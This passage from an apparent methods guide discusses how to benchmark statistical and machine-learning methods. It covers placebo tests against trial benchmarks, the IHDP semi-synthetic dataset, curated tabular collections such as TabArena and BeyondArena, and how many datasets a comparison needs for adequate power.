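The comparison of trainees with survey men also fails the placebo test. Every method found a large negative effect on 1975 earnings, even after trimming. The methods reliably estimate how much the trainees' earnings differ from those of similar-looking survey men, but this difference is the effect of training only if the two groups don't also differ in something unmeasured, such as perseverance. By contrast, in a study of lottery winners with six years of earlier earnings on record, the placebo tests supported the analysis.

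The $886 benchmark is also uncertain. Its standard error is $476, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −$50 to $1,820. A method that misses the benchmark by a few hundred dollars may therefore be no worse than one that matches it.

Newer data are much larger. In December 2022 Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random group of computers, while other users could turn it on themselves. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, compared the two groups and published the data. For one of their two outcomes, a general measure of performance, all five of their methods gave confidence intervals that included the trial's estimate after Young and Dillon trimmed the sample and tuned the models carefully. With badly tuned models, even the most sophisticated method did no better than a raw comparison of users and non-users.

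No method accurately estimated the feature's effect on the outcome it was meant to change. The best estimates were a 54% fall, compared with 43% in the trial. Young and Dillon then ran a common check, calculating how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to explain away the whole effect. The estimates passed easily because the effect was so large. The check can support a claim that the feature has some effect, but it did not detect that the estimated size was wrong.

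### Letting chance decide who may choose

A method that misses LaLonde's benchmark is not necessarily flawed. The men in the survey control group lived in different places and answered different questionnaires from those in the experimental control group, so the two groups differ in more than how their members were selected. Shadish, Clark and Steiner removed these differences by using a version of the doubly randomised preference trial in *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?* (2008).

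They recruited 445 psychology students and split them at random into two groups, using month of birth. They randomly assigned the 235 students in one group to a 15-minute lesson in either mathematics or vocabulary. The other 210 chose their own lesson, and 131 of them picked vocabulary. All the students attended the same sessions and took the same test, so the groups differed only in whether students chose their lesson. The table shows how many points each lesson added to scores in its own subject.

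| Students and method | Mathematics, out of 18 | Vocabulary, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised | 4.01 | 8.25 |
| Self-chosen, no adjustment | 5.01 | 9.00 |
| Self-chosen, regression on all the measured variables | 3.85 | 8.21 |
| Self-chosen, propensity scores from sex, age, marital status and race | 4.84 | 8.77 |

Shadish and colleagues calculated that regression removed 84% of the bias in mathematics and 94% in vocabulary. Propensity scores based on 25 variables, including earlier test scores and how much the students liked mathematics, removed between 59% and 96% of the bias. Propensity scores based on only four easily obtained facts about each student removed little of it.

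Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, object that 445 students are too few to support such claims. The bias in mathematics is the difference between 5.01 and 4.01. The two figures have standard errors of 0.55 and 0.35, so the difference has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.55^2+0.35^2}\approx 0.65.$$

The bias of 1 point is about 1.5 standard errors from zero, and the one in vocabulary is about 1.2. A method can't be credited with removing 84% of a bias that may not exist. Shadish and colleagues call the evidence for a difference "borderline". They would have needed roughly 1,500 students for an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 1 point, and nearly 6,000 for the same chance of detecting half a point.

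Ranking the adjustments is even harder. The eight analyses with full propensity scores all estimate the effect in mathematics at between 3.60 and 3.74, with standard errors of at least 0.40. Because these analyses use the same students, a researcher can compare them with each other more precisely than with the randomised half. But as Eckles and Bakshy point out, any evidence of bias from comparing them with each other comes only from the students who chose their treatment.

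Keller, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *A new four-arm within-study comparison*, used this design with 2,200 participants, a number chosen in advance to detect differences between the two kinds of estimate. They asked all participants which lesson they preferred, then assigned the lessons at random. An analyst can imitate a study in which people choose their own lesson by keeping only the participants who got their preference, and can also measure the effect separately for people who wanted mathematics and people who didn't. The team registered its plan and made the data public.

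Eckles and Bakshy used a far larger experiment, in which Facebook had randomly hidden some of the links that people's friends shared. This showed how much seeing a link makes someone share it too. When they replaced the randomised control group with 677 million observations from outside the experiment, the unadjusted comparison overstated the effect by 320%. Adjusting for demographic variables such as age barely helped, which fits the result for the four convenient variables. Adjusting for closely related past behaviour removed 91% of the bias, and a model that used more than 3,700 kinds of past behaviour removed over 97%. Both researchers had financial interests in Facebook. Few analysts have data like these, and the approach offers less for rare or new behaviour because it relies on records of past behaviour.

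### Real infants with artificial outcomes

Few trials can serve as benchmarks, and they mostly give an average effect, while many newer methods estimate how the effect differs from person to person. *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?* (2024) points out that techniques for scoring such estimates on real data lack the same information as the methods they score. Researchers therefore often use semi-synthetic data, which combine real input variables with artificial outcomes. These data preserve how real people's characteristics go together, unlike the fully artificial data of a simulation study.

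The standard example is IHDP, named after the Infant Health and Development Program, a randomised trial of an intervention for premature babies with low birth weight. Jennifer Hill built the benchmark from it in 2011. Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, describe the version that most machine-learning papers use:

1. Hill started from the trial's records and removed the treated infants whose mothers were not white. This left 139 treated and 608 untreated infants, who now differ systematically, as they would if nobody had randomised them.
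2. She kept 25 real variables for each infant, and whether the infant was treated, but replaced the real outcomes.
3. A computer gives each variable a random weight, which is zero 60% of the time, and adds up the weighted variables into a score s for each infant.
4. Leaving out a fixed offset, the expected outcome is e^s without treatment and s + c with it. The constant c makes the average effect on the treated infants equal to 4.
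5. A method sees only the outcome that matches each infant's real treatment. The researcher compares its estimated effects with the true ones.

Repeating steps 3 to 5 with new weights gives the usual 100 datasets. All of them contain the same 747 infants, with the same 139 treated, so together they amount to a single source of data.

If c is 6, an infant with a score of 0 has an expected outcome of 1 without treatment and 6 with it, an effect of 5. At a score of 2, the expected outcomes are 7.4 and 8, so the effect is 0.6. At a score of 3, they are 20.1 and 9, so the effect is −11.1 and the treatment does harm. A few infants with high scores therefore have effects very different from everyone else's.

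Curth and van der Schaar found several reasons in the design of these data why a neural network called TARNet beats the causal forest, a popular statistical method, by a wide margin. A forest averages over similar infants, so it does poorly on the few at the steep end of the curve. The causal forest also estimates the effect directly, which helps when the effect follows a simpler pattern than the outcomes do. Here the effect is not simpler, because one outcome follows a curve and the other a straight line. TARNet estimates the two outcomes and subtracts. It also learns shared features for both, which suits these data because the formulas for the two outcomes contain the same score.

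The usual simple average of the errors across the 100 datasets adds to the neural networks' advantage over the forests. The standard deviation of the effects between infants ranges from 0.04 to 51.5 among them, and the average depends mostly on the few datasets with the most variation, where the forests do worst. The forests beat the neural networks on the datasets with little variation.

Curth and van der Schaar then changed only the treated outcome, adding the untreated outcome e^s to it, so that the effect became s + c, a straight line. The infants and their treatments stayed the same, but the ranking of the methods almost completely reversed, and the causal forest was now best throughout. Neither version is more realistic. Hill did not design the formulas to imitate real infants, but used them as one of several settings for comparing methods. Later authors made one of those settings the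 standard test.

Researchers still test new methods on IHDP. *B-SLIM* (November 2026) does so, though it also refers readers to a critical discussion of the benchmark. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) notes another known weakness of IHDP. Some kinds of infant appear almost only in one group, which can make methods that rely on propensity scores unstable.

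RealCause, a newer tool, tries to reduce the researcher's influence by generating artificial outcomes with a model trained on real data. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested how stable it is on IHDP. They first reproduced the original result, an error of 0.17 for an average effect of 4.02. When they changed only the random seed, the error averaged 0.38 and reached 1.77. Across the 100 sets of outcomes, it averaged 0.95 and reached 9.45. The ranking of methods was also unstable, and a method that came first under one seed could be among the worst under another. Poinsot and colleagues consider artificial data essential, but they want researchers to vary choices such as the seed and to test methods where the methods' assumptions fail.

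*Towards Optimal Estimators for Randomized Control Trials* (2026) cites earlier work in which methods ranked considerably differently on synthetic and real data, and evaluates methods on collections of real trials rather than on synthetic data. In *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) combine semi-synthetic data with negative controls from real trials. These controls are outcomes from before the treatment, such as earlier earnings, taken from one trial of HIV drugs and two of cash bonuses for unemployed people who found work. The true effect on these outcomes is zero for every person, and individual effects are rarely known in real data.

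They ran ten methods on the three trials and on three semi-synthetic benchmarks, and no method was best on all six. CausalFM, a neural network that its developers trained in advance on artificial datasets, came ninth, eighth and eighth on the semi-synthetic benchmarks, but second, second and first on the trials, where the true effect was zero. A method biased towards small effects would produce this pattern, and one that always estimated zero would have ranked first on all three trials. A researcher could add a positive control to the same data by raising the earlier earnings of everyone in the treated group by $1,000 and checking whether each method estimates an effect of about $1,000.

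## Choosing a varied collection of datasets

The ranking of predictive methods changes from one dataset to the next, as it did for the causal methods that Jung and colleagues tested. An author who makes a general claim therefore needs to explain how she chose her data, but few do. Of the 58 full papers at the 2024 ACM Conference on Recommender Systems, only 8 explained why their datasets suited the experiment, according to a count cited in *FINALLY* (Owie, 2026). The other 50 teams may have had good reasons for their choices, but readers can't tell. Of all 58 papers, 22 used data from Amazon and 20 used the MovieLens film ratings.

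### Starting from the claim

*Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* (Weber, Saelens and colleagues, 2019) advises researchers to define the purpose and scope of a comparison first. *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (Van Mechelen, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways of choosing datasets to fit that scope. Working top-down, a researcher describes the kind of data her claim covers, much as researchers running a clinical trial specify which patients they will admit, and then looks for datasets that match. Working bottom-up, she starts from one dataset and looks for others like it.

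The statistician with the blood-pressure method might write a profile that specifies yes-or-no outcomes, 500 to 10,000 patients, and at most 50 measurements per patient. She also has to say which future patients the method is for, because the right way to split the data depends on this.

- If she wants to fill gaps in the hospital's existing records, a random split is right.
- If she wants to predict for next year's patients, she should train on earlier patients and test on later ones.
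- If she wants other hospitals to use the method, she needs records from several hospitals and should test on hospitals that she left out of training entirely.

A method can do well in the first case and badly in the third. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested the effect of randomly splitting grouped data, which contain several records from each hospital, customer or other source. About a quarter of all pairs of methods swapped places in the ranking on one example dataset, and about a fifth did on the other.

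### Ten rules and 1,053 candidates

The rules for admitting datasets should exist before the first method runs. Afterwards the author knows which datasets help her, and any rule she writes may reflect that. The most thorough published example for ordinary tables of data comes from Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*. They wanted a public, continuously maintained comparison of methods for small and medium-sized tables. A dataset had to meet ten conditions:

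1. The dataset and its task appear only once in the collection.
2. A random split suits the original problem.
3. The data were a table to begin with, and not images, sound or text that somebody converted into one.
4. The data are real, and no formula or simulation generated them.
5. Somebody published the data for a real prediction problem.
6. There are between 500 and 250,000 training cases.
7. A version exists without harmful preprocessing, such as a step that leaks the answers into the other columns.
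8. The licence allows scientific use.
9. A program can download the data automatically.
10. The task raises no obvious ethical concerns. This rule excluded the Boston housing data.

The team took every dataset from 13 earlier benchmark studies as a candidate. The 13 lists have 1,619 entries but only 1,053 different names. Two team members then investigated the candidates. A computer could check sizes and matching names, but most of the other rules required someone to find out where the data came from, often by reading the original paper.

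Only 51 datasets passed. Many candidates were tiny and seem to have come from textbooks and tutorials. The team found a publication date for 142 of the tiny ones, and only four were newer than 2010. At least 16 candidates were images of handwritten digits or letters. Several promising datasets from Kaggle had licences that were too restrictive. The other rules left 119 datasets, and the team excluded 68 of them because they needed a split by time or by group. Earlier studies had split those 68 at random.

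Only 13 of the 176 datasets in TabZilla and nine of the 72 in OpenML-CC18, both well-known collections, passed TabArena's screening. Datasets that failed can still be useful for other purposes. All eight in the TabReD collection failed, but TabReD exists to test methods on data that change over time, which TabArena's first version deliberately left out.

The team published its notes on each dataset and invited other researchers to challenge them. It stopped checking a dataset as soon as it found a clear violation of one rule, so its chart of exclusions shows only the first reason it noticed. Anyone who wants to relax a rule therefore has to check the excluded datasets again. An author with 40 candidates can do better by printing one line for each, with its source, its version and every rule it broke.

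Careful selection rules can still admit heavily used datasets. None of TabArena's ten rules concerns how often earlier papers have used a dataset, and its 51 datasets include the Pima diabetes and German credit data. An author who wants to avoid well-worn data has to add such a rule.

### How a large collection can be narrow

TabArena removed duplicates in four stages. The first matched names automatically, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The other three were manual and removed, in order, copies of the same dataset listed under different names in different studies, other versions of the same data, and separate datasets that pose the same task and come from the same source.

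At the third stage they found 254 alternative versions, mostly from a collection called PMLB. Of these, 118 were artificial data from equations in Richard Feynman's physics lectures, and 62 came from formulas that Jerome Friedman, one of Hand's critics, had devised to generate test data. These two large source families, like the yeast datasets in the SMOTE papers, make up 180 of the 450 datasets the team gathered from PMLB and its smaller offshoot.

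Suppose a new method that is good at recovering smooth formulas beats its rival on all 180 of these datasets but on only 108 (40%) of the other 270. Its author can truthfully report a win on 288 of the 450 datasets, or 64%. If each of the two families counts as one dataset, the method wins on 110 of 272, or 40%.

Related datasets often have names that don't reveal the connection. The organisers of a series of machine-learning contests released datasets under meaningless names. Most were altered versions of existing data, and later benchmarks included the same data twice. *OmniTabBench* (2026) collects 3,030 datasets, many more than TabArena. A collection that large can show how performance changes with the size or type of a table, but the number of datasets doesn't show how many independent sources they come from.

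### Two ways to measure variety

The simplest way to measure variety is to describe each dataset with numbers, such as how many cases and variables it has, how rare the rarer outcome is, how many values are missing and how noisy the data are. Researchers can then see which parts of their claim the collection covers. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the datasets in TabArena have between 748 and 150,000 rows, with a median of 6,497. They have between 4 and 1,776 variables, with a median of 17, and only six have more than 100. The collection therefore provides little evidence about how methods perform on tables with hundreds of variables.

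A collection can cover every characteristic and still miss combinations of them. BeyondArena, the larger collection that *Beyond IID* introduces, has many time-ordered datasets and many large ones, but 57% of the time-ordered datasets have more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others. Some methods appeared to do badly on time-ordered data, but the difficulty was mostly the size of the datasets. Simulated data avoid this problem because a researcher can change one characteristic and hold the rest fixed. With real datasets, she has to look for the missing combinations, such as small time-ordered datasets.

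The second way to measure variety is to compare how methods perform. Two datasets from different fields may rank all methods alike, in which case the second adds little. Spearman's correlation measures the agreement between two rankings of m methods:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where d_i is the difference between the two ranks of method i. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. In this made-up example, datasets A and B have a correlation of 0.6, and A and C have one of −1.

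| Method | Rank on A | Rank on B | Rank on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Random forest | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Boosted trees | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Neural network | 4 | 3 | 1 |

If the author can afford only two datasets, A and C would teach her more than A and B.

*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to fairness methods, which adjust a classifier so that it treats groups such as men and women more equally. Research on these methods has relied heavily on a few datasets, including the German credit data. The paper's corpus, FairGround, has 44 datasets with between 118 and 3.2 million records. Researchers can use each dataset for several tests by looking at fairness by sex, by age, or by both together. This gives 136 scenarios, though they still come from only 44 datasets.

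The team ran seven fairness methods and a plain logistic regression on every scenario, with five random splits each, for a total of 5,440 models. They compared each fairness method with plain logistic regression on two measures of accuracy and two of fairness. Often a method changed a score by no more than 0.01. No method was consistently the best, and the rankings varied considerably between scenarios. How well the methods worked depended partly on how easily the other variables reveal a person's group. For example, if occupation and income reveal a person's sex, deleting the column for sex achieves little.

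Simson and colleagues then wrote a program that builds small, varied collections. It starts with the scenario whose results have the lowest average correlation with those of all the others. It keeps adding the scenario that agrees least with those already chosen, taking at most one from each dataset. They made one collection of five scenarios and another of 22, the point at which no remaining scenario had a negative average correlation with the collection.

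The program treats a dataset as informative if it ranks methods differently from the other datasets. But a small, noisy dataset will also do this, because its ranking is mostly due to chance. An author who uses this approach should check that each chosen dataset gives about the same ranking when she splits the data differently.

### Smith-Miles's maps of datasets

The mathematician Kate Smith-Miles and her colleagues combine the two kinds of measurement in a technique called instance space analysis. Smith-Miles and Muñoz, in *Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing*, offer it as an alternative to reporting a method's average over a set of test problems. The software paper *instancespace* (2025) makes the same complaint about averages, which hide a method's weaknesses, and lists applications from self-driving cars to sports timetables. For classification it works roughly like this:

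1. Describe every dataset with numbers, and run several methods on all of them.
2. Keep the numbers that are related to how hard the datasets are for particular methods.
3. Combine them into two coordinates, so that each dataset becomes a point on a map and similar datasets lie close together.
4. Mark the region where each method does well. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) calls this region the method's footprint.
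5. Look for empty areas, and create new datasets to fill them.

Muñoz, Villanova and colleagues (2018), in *Instance spaces for machine learning classification*, mapped the datasets from the UCI repository that most machine-learning researchers use. According to *Learning and Model Fitting* on the group's MATILDA website, these benchmarks were less diverse than one would want for studying the strengths and weaknesses of the ten classification algorithms.

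The important gap was a lack of datasets that are hard for one algorithm and easy for others. Muñoz and Smith-Miles report in *Generating custom classification datasets by targeting the instance space* that most UCI datasets are not challenging enough to expose weaknesses unique to one algorithm. If ten classifiers all do well on the same datasets and badly on the same others, adding 50 more datasets of this kind won't show a researcher when to prefer one classifier. To fill the gap, Muñoz and Smith-Miles generate artificial datasets aimed at chosen points on the map.

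An empty area can also mean that real data never look like that, in which case a dataset made to fill it has the same weakness as an unrealistic simulation. The map also depends on the algorithms used to draw it. A new method may be sensitive to something that did not affect the earlier ten, such as the order of the rows, and the map would not show this. The author should therefore run her own method on the datasets and draw the map again.

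Pereira and colleagues used such maps to select sets of benchmark datasets automatically. Their sets were more diverse than those chosen at random or by a clustering method, and better at challenging algorithms at different levels of difficulty.

### Datasets on which the method should fail

Van Mechelen and colleagues recommend that the inventor of a method include "foils", cases in which it doesn't work. They think foils are especially useful for showing what the method is for. If the blood-pressure method assumes that a drug's effect grows smoothly with the dose, a good foil would be real data on a drug that works only above a threshold.

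The foil has to be a dataset on which some other method succeeds. If every method fails, the data may contain nothing to predict. Weber and colleagues describe a biology contest in which several algorithms had perfect scores on two datasets and none did well on a third, so none of the three datasets could separate the good methods from the bad. The author should also report the foils separately, because adding ten of them to the average would distort it as much as leaving out ten ordinary datasets on which the method did badly.

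The recent history of methods for tables shows what happens when a field lacks such cases. Erickson and colleagues ran 16 methods on their 51 datasets, training about 25 million models, which took roughly 15 years of computing time. They rated the methods on the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 in a head-to-head comparison. These are the leaders after the team had tuned each method and combined several tuned versions of it:

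| Method | Type | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1,569 |
| TabM | Neural network | 1,552 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,532 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,489 |

Boosted trees are many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. RealMLP leads LightGBM by 37 points, so it would win about 55% of comparisons between them, and their margins of error overlap. With tuning alone, CatBoost came first. The long dispute over whether trees or neural networks are better for tables therefore depended partly on how much work researchers put into each. Erickson and colleagues call it a false choice because combining both types beat using either one alone.

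Their most striking result was that TabPFNv2, a tabular foundation model, beat the other methods by a large margin on the 33 datasets with at most 10,000 training cases and 500 variables. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on a great many other tables. Given a new table, they predict the missing outcomes from the completed rows, without further training.

*Beyond IID* argues that standard benchmarks mostly cover tasks on which these models already excel. For BeyondArena, a team that includes several of TabArena's maintainers revised the rules to admit grouped and time-ordered data, tables with text, and tables with as few as 100 training cases or more than a million. They considered 1,128 datasets and kept 142. The majority of the candidates were duplicates, did not represent a real application, or had not come from a prediction task. *TabAbax* (2026), a report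 on a newer foundation model that its developers tested on both collections, gives their make-up:

| Collection | Datasets | Under 10,000 rows | 10,000 to 100,000 | Over 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabArena | 51 | 29 | 20 | 2 |
| BeyondArena | 142 | 80 | 35 | 27 |

The team ran 11 methods, three of them foundation models. On half of the datasets, a foundation model was significantly better than every other kind of method, and on another 20%, at least one foundation model matched the best of the other methods. On the remaining 42 datasets, the foundation models were clearly worse. The team then tried to predict the best foundation model's rank from the characteristics of each dataset. Only having more than 100,000 training rows and having grouped data made a significant difference. Neither problem could have shown up in TabArena, because it excluded grouped data and had only two very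 large tables.

For a hospital that wants to predict outcomes for patients from other hospitals, the result on grouped data matters more than the overall ranking. The foundation models still lead on small tables, and someone with 1,000 ordinary records can rely on that result.

### Letting an algorithm pick the datasets

Running every method on 142 datasets is expensive. BeyondArena cost about $50,000 in computing, so researchers want smaller sets that give the same results. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) compared several ways of choosing them. Using published scores from three fields, they ranked methods by average rank over all the datasets in each field, then checked how well a small subset reproduced the full ranking.

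One of the better strategies, farthest-first, needs only a numerical description of each dataset. It starts with the dataset farthest from the average, then repeatedly adds the one farthest from its nearest already-chosen dataset. Suppose four datasets are each described by a single number, with values 1, 2, 3 and 10. Their average is 4, so the procedure starts with 10, then adds 1, which is farthest from 10. It adds 3 next, because the dataset at 3 is two units from its nearest chosen dataset, while the dataset at 2 is only one unit away.

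Gusev and Zaytsev tried subsets of 2 to 20 datasets and repeated the experiment 200 times, each time with a random 80% of the datasets available. They report totals over all subset sizes. The table shows these totals converted to an average Spearman correlation with the full ranking.

| Field | Datasets | Methods | Random subset | Farthest-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying time series | 112 | 35 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
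| Language processing | 57 | 31 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Recommender systems | 30 | 9 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

For time series, the best strategy reached a correlation of 0.95 with only five datasets. But random subsets did nearly as well on average, and for recommender systems no strategy consistently beat them. Gusev and Zaytsev conclude that selection helps only when the numbers that describe the datasets capture what makes methods rank differently. The reported gains for time series and language may be slightly too high, because the published comparison shows each strategy with the dataset description that worked best for it, an advantage that random selection did not have.

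Gusev and Zaytsev look for datasets that reproduce the average ranking, which a developer can use to check quickly whether a new version has improved. In FairGround, Simson and colleagues look for datasets whose results differ from each other, which an author needs if she wants to know where her method fails. In either case, any gaps in the original collection remain in the subset, because the subset is judged only by how well it agrees with that collection or how much of its variety it captures.

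Owie's thesis is about completing a set of datasets when some are already fixed. FINALLY is a website that does this for research on recommender systems. A researcher enters the datasets she must include, the size of the set and any limits on the rest, and the program proposes datasets to add. It treats each algorithm's score on a dataset as a coordinate, so every dataset is a point, and the points of a varied set are widely spread. One of its two measures of spread uses the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points.

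Owie tested the program in 420 runs, covering ten different requests. Every set met the researcher's conditions. For each request, the sets designed to be varied had a greater spread than all 30 random sets. The program maximises spread, so this shows that it works as intended. Owie states that the results do not show that the recommended sets are scientifically suitable or better in practice than others.

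### Objections to curated collections

A good collection attracts users, but it becomes a less reliable test the more they use it. TabArena started in 2025 with 16 methods, and *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) reports that by June 2026 its leaderboard compared 27 on the same 51 datasets. Because the correct answers and earlier results are public, it is easy to try one version of a new method after another. An average over 51 datasets is harder to inflate by luck than a score on one, but more than half of the datasets have fewer than 10,000 rows.

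Maintainers can replace datasets in numbered versions of a collection, and authors can add their own. *TabReliBench* (2026) starts with TabArena's 51 datasets and adds others from the OpenML repository under stated rules, for a total of 241. An author can also develop a method on half of a collection and test it on the other half only at the end. Weber and colleagues warn against using the same dataset for both development and final testing. Ignoring the standard collections is also a problem, and *OmniTabBench* reports that many recent studies of methods for tabular data use none of them.

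The second objection is that the curators may have a stake in the results. A limit on size or a ban on grouped data favours some methods, whatever the reason for it. Several of the people who built TabArena had also developed methods that it ranks, including RealMLP and TabPFNv2, and one works for a company that builds foundation models for tables. They disclose this, and their published notes let others check their decisions. The larger collection offers some reassurance, because developers of foundation models took part in the study that showed where such models fail.

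Even so, some choices could bias the results in either direction. BeyondArena tried only 25 settings for each traditional method, compared with 200 in TabArena, which may have hurt those methods' performance. On the other hand, its way of preparing grouped data put one foundation model, TabPFN-2.6, at a disadvantage. At least one of four curators reviewed each selected dataset, but only 51% had a second reviewer, and BeyondArena acknowledges that some of its rules require subjective judgement.

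The third objection has no remedy. Van Mechelen and colleagues suggest treating a collection as a sample from a population of datasets, and ask what that population is and whether the sample represents it. Public datasets are those that someone was able and willing to release. Nearly 60% of those in FairGround come from the United States, and when Simson and colleagues allowed only one dataset per country, they were left with ten datasets. Longjohn and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,800 text datasets in which 69% had no stated licence on Hugging Face. A strict rule on licences could therefore remove most of a field's data for reasons unrelated to the problems the data describe.

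An overall average therefore depends on a mixture of datasets that nobody chose to match the real world. When the BeyondArena team left out the 22 datasets with more than 100,000 training rows, the foundation models caught up with the traditional methods on several kinds of data where they had trailed. Neither ranking is right for practice in general, because nobody knows what share of real problems are that large. Van Mechelen and colleagues distinguish such overall answers from conditional ones, which specify the kinds of data on which one method beats another. A conditional answer is much less sensitive to the mixture. With one, the hospital can look up the results for tables of its own size.

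## How many datasets are needed, and how to combine the results

Results for tables of the hospital's size are still an average over some number of datasets, which don't include the hospital's own records. The hospital needs to know how a method will do on a dataset that nobody has tried yet. In a 1998 review of ways to compare learning algorithms, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich called this perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning. Thousands of patients from one hospital can't answer it because they all come from one population, and each dataset counts as a single observation when the claim is about a whole class of problems.

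### Why more cross-validation doesn't help

Boulesteix, Hable and colleagues (2013), in *A Statistical Framework for Hypothesis Testing in Real Data Comparison Studies*, treat the datasets in a comparison as a random sample from a field of application. On each dataset they take the difference between two methods' error rates, which is the gain from using the better one. These gains vary for two reasons. One method really does suit some datasets better than others, and every dataset has a limited number of cases, so each gain is measured with some error. The two variances add up:

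$$\sigma^2=\tau^2+s^2,$$

where τ is the standard deviation of the true gains across datasets and s is the typical error in measuring one of them. The average gain over L datasets has a standard error of σ/√L.

Suppose that τ is 4 percentage points and s is 3, so that σ is 5. With five datasets, the standard error of the average gain is 2.2 points. Measuring the gain perfectly on all five would reduce it only to 1.8 points. Using ten datasets, with the same measurement error on each, would reduce it to 1.6.

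Repeating cross-validation with new random splits reduces s but not τ, and it can create false confidence. Suppose an author runs ten-fold cross-validation 100 times on one dataset, which gives 1,000 differences between her method and its rival. If they average 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 4, an ordinary t-test gives a value of about 4, which looks like strong evidence. But all 1,000 differences come from the same few hundred patients, so they still amount to one dataset.

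In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) uses resampling only to get a reliable score for each dataset. He points out that testing across datasets is easier than testing on one, because scores from separate datasets are independent, unlike scores from overlapping training sets.

### The number of datasets

The number needed follows from the standard error. A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference when the average gain is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true average gain is δ, the test will detect it 80% of the time when δ lies another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. So δ must equal (1.96 + 0.84) × σ/√L, and solving for L gives

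$$L\approx\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

where the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. For an average gain of 2 points that varies by 5 points between datasets, this is (2.8 × 5/2)², or about 50 datasets. The table gives the number for other gains and spreads. A t-test has to estimate the spread from the same data and needs about two more in each case.

| True average gain | Spread of 3 points | Spread of 5 points | Spread of 10 points |
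|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 71 | 197 | 785 |
| 2 points | 18 | 50 | 197 |
| 5 points | 3 | 8 | 32 |

These spreads are realistic for at least one field, the diagnosis of cancer from gene activity. Boulesteix and Hable's team calculated the spreads in three neutral comparisons of diagnostic methods, which covered 6, 7 and 11 datasets. Most pairs of methods had spreads in about this range, and the team concluded that most published comparisons have far too few datasets. Boulesteix and colleagues had noted in an earlier plea for neutral studies that comparisons often include up to 10 or 15 datasets. With 10 to 15 datasets, the chance of detecting a gain of 2 points when the spread is 5 is only 24% to 34%.

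With five datasets, the median in older surveys, the chance of a significant result is about 14%. The few studies that get one will exaggerate the gain, because with five datasets the observed average gain must be at least 4.4 points, more than twice the true one, to be significant. A typical recent SMOTE paper, with 23 datasets, would have a 48% chance of a significant result if its datasets were unrelated.

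A comparison by Boulesteix and Hable's team on 50 gene-activity datasets shows how much depends on the spread. They tested four versions of one simple classifier, using all the genes or only the 500, 20 or 10 that differed most between the two groups of patients.

| Better version | Worse version | Average gain | Spread | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 genes | All genes | 3.8 points | 6 points | 0.00005 |
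| 10 genes | All genes | 3.6 points | 10 points | 0.009 |
| 20 genes | 10 genes | 0.9 points | 2 points | 0.0002 |
| 20 genes | 500 genes | 0.7 points | 6 points | 0.19 |

The gain of 0.9 points is clear because two versions that differ by only ten genes behave alike on most datasets. The gain of 0.7 points would take nearly 600 datasets to confirm. (The team seems to have tested each pair only in the direction the results favoured, so a cautious reader would double the p-values. The conclusions stay the same.)

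An author planning a study has to supply δ and σ. For δ, she can use the smallest gain that would make anyone change methods. Boulesteix and Hable's team suggest estimating σ from a pilot study, but a small pilot gives an imprecise estimate. If six datasets give a spread of 5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true spread runs from about 3 to 12, so the study could need anywhere from 20 to nearly 300 datasets. Published tables of scores for similar methods provide more information.

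If a field has a fixed benchmark, an author can't choose L, the number of datasets, but she can calculate which gains the benchmark can detect. *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison* (2018) does this for a collection of 100 test problems, using a one-sided test at the strict 1% level. The test has an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 0.32 times the spread, but only about a 55% chance if the gain is 0.25 times the spread. An author can also narrow her claim. A method for predicting blood pressure from hospital records probably has a more consistent gain than a method for all tabular data, so she would need fewer datasets to test it, as long as they are all of that kind.

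These figures assume that the datasets are a random sample from the field, which is never quite true of public datasets. Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2016), in *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, therefore regard a result as valid only for the source of the data, such as one repository, and not for the whole field. The calculation can show that a study uses too few datasets, but using enough of them doesn't make the study representative.

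### Datasets that come from the same source

Datasets from one source family, such as the many two-class versions of the yeast data, tend to favour the same methods. If the gains on two datasets from the same family have correlation ρ, and every family has m members, then L datasets are worth only

$$L_{\text{eff}}=\frac{L}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 20 datasets in five families of four, with a correlation of 0.5. The denominator is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 20 count as 8. The chance of detecting the 2-point gain falls from 43% to 20%.

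The formula also implies that a family never counts for more than 1/ρ datasets, however many members it has. If the correlation is 0.5, that limit is two, and the 14 versions of the yeast data in the SMOTE papers would together count as 1.9 datasets.

The correlation is hard to estimate from a few families, and it differs from one pair of methods to another. Using each family's average gain as a single observation avoids having to estimate it. In the example, this leaves 5 observations instead of 8, which loses some information but can't overstate the evidence.

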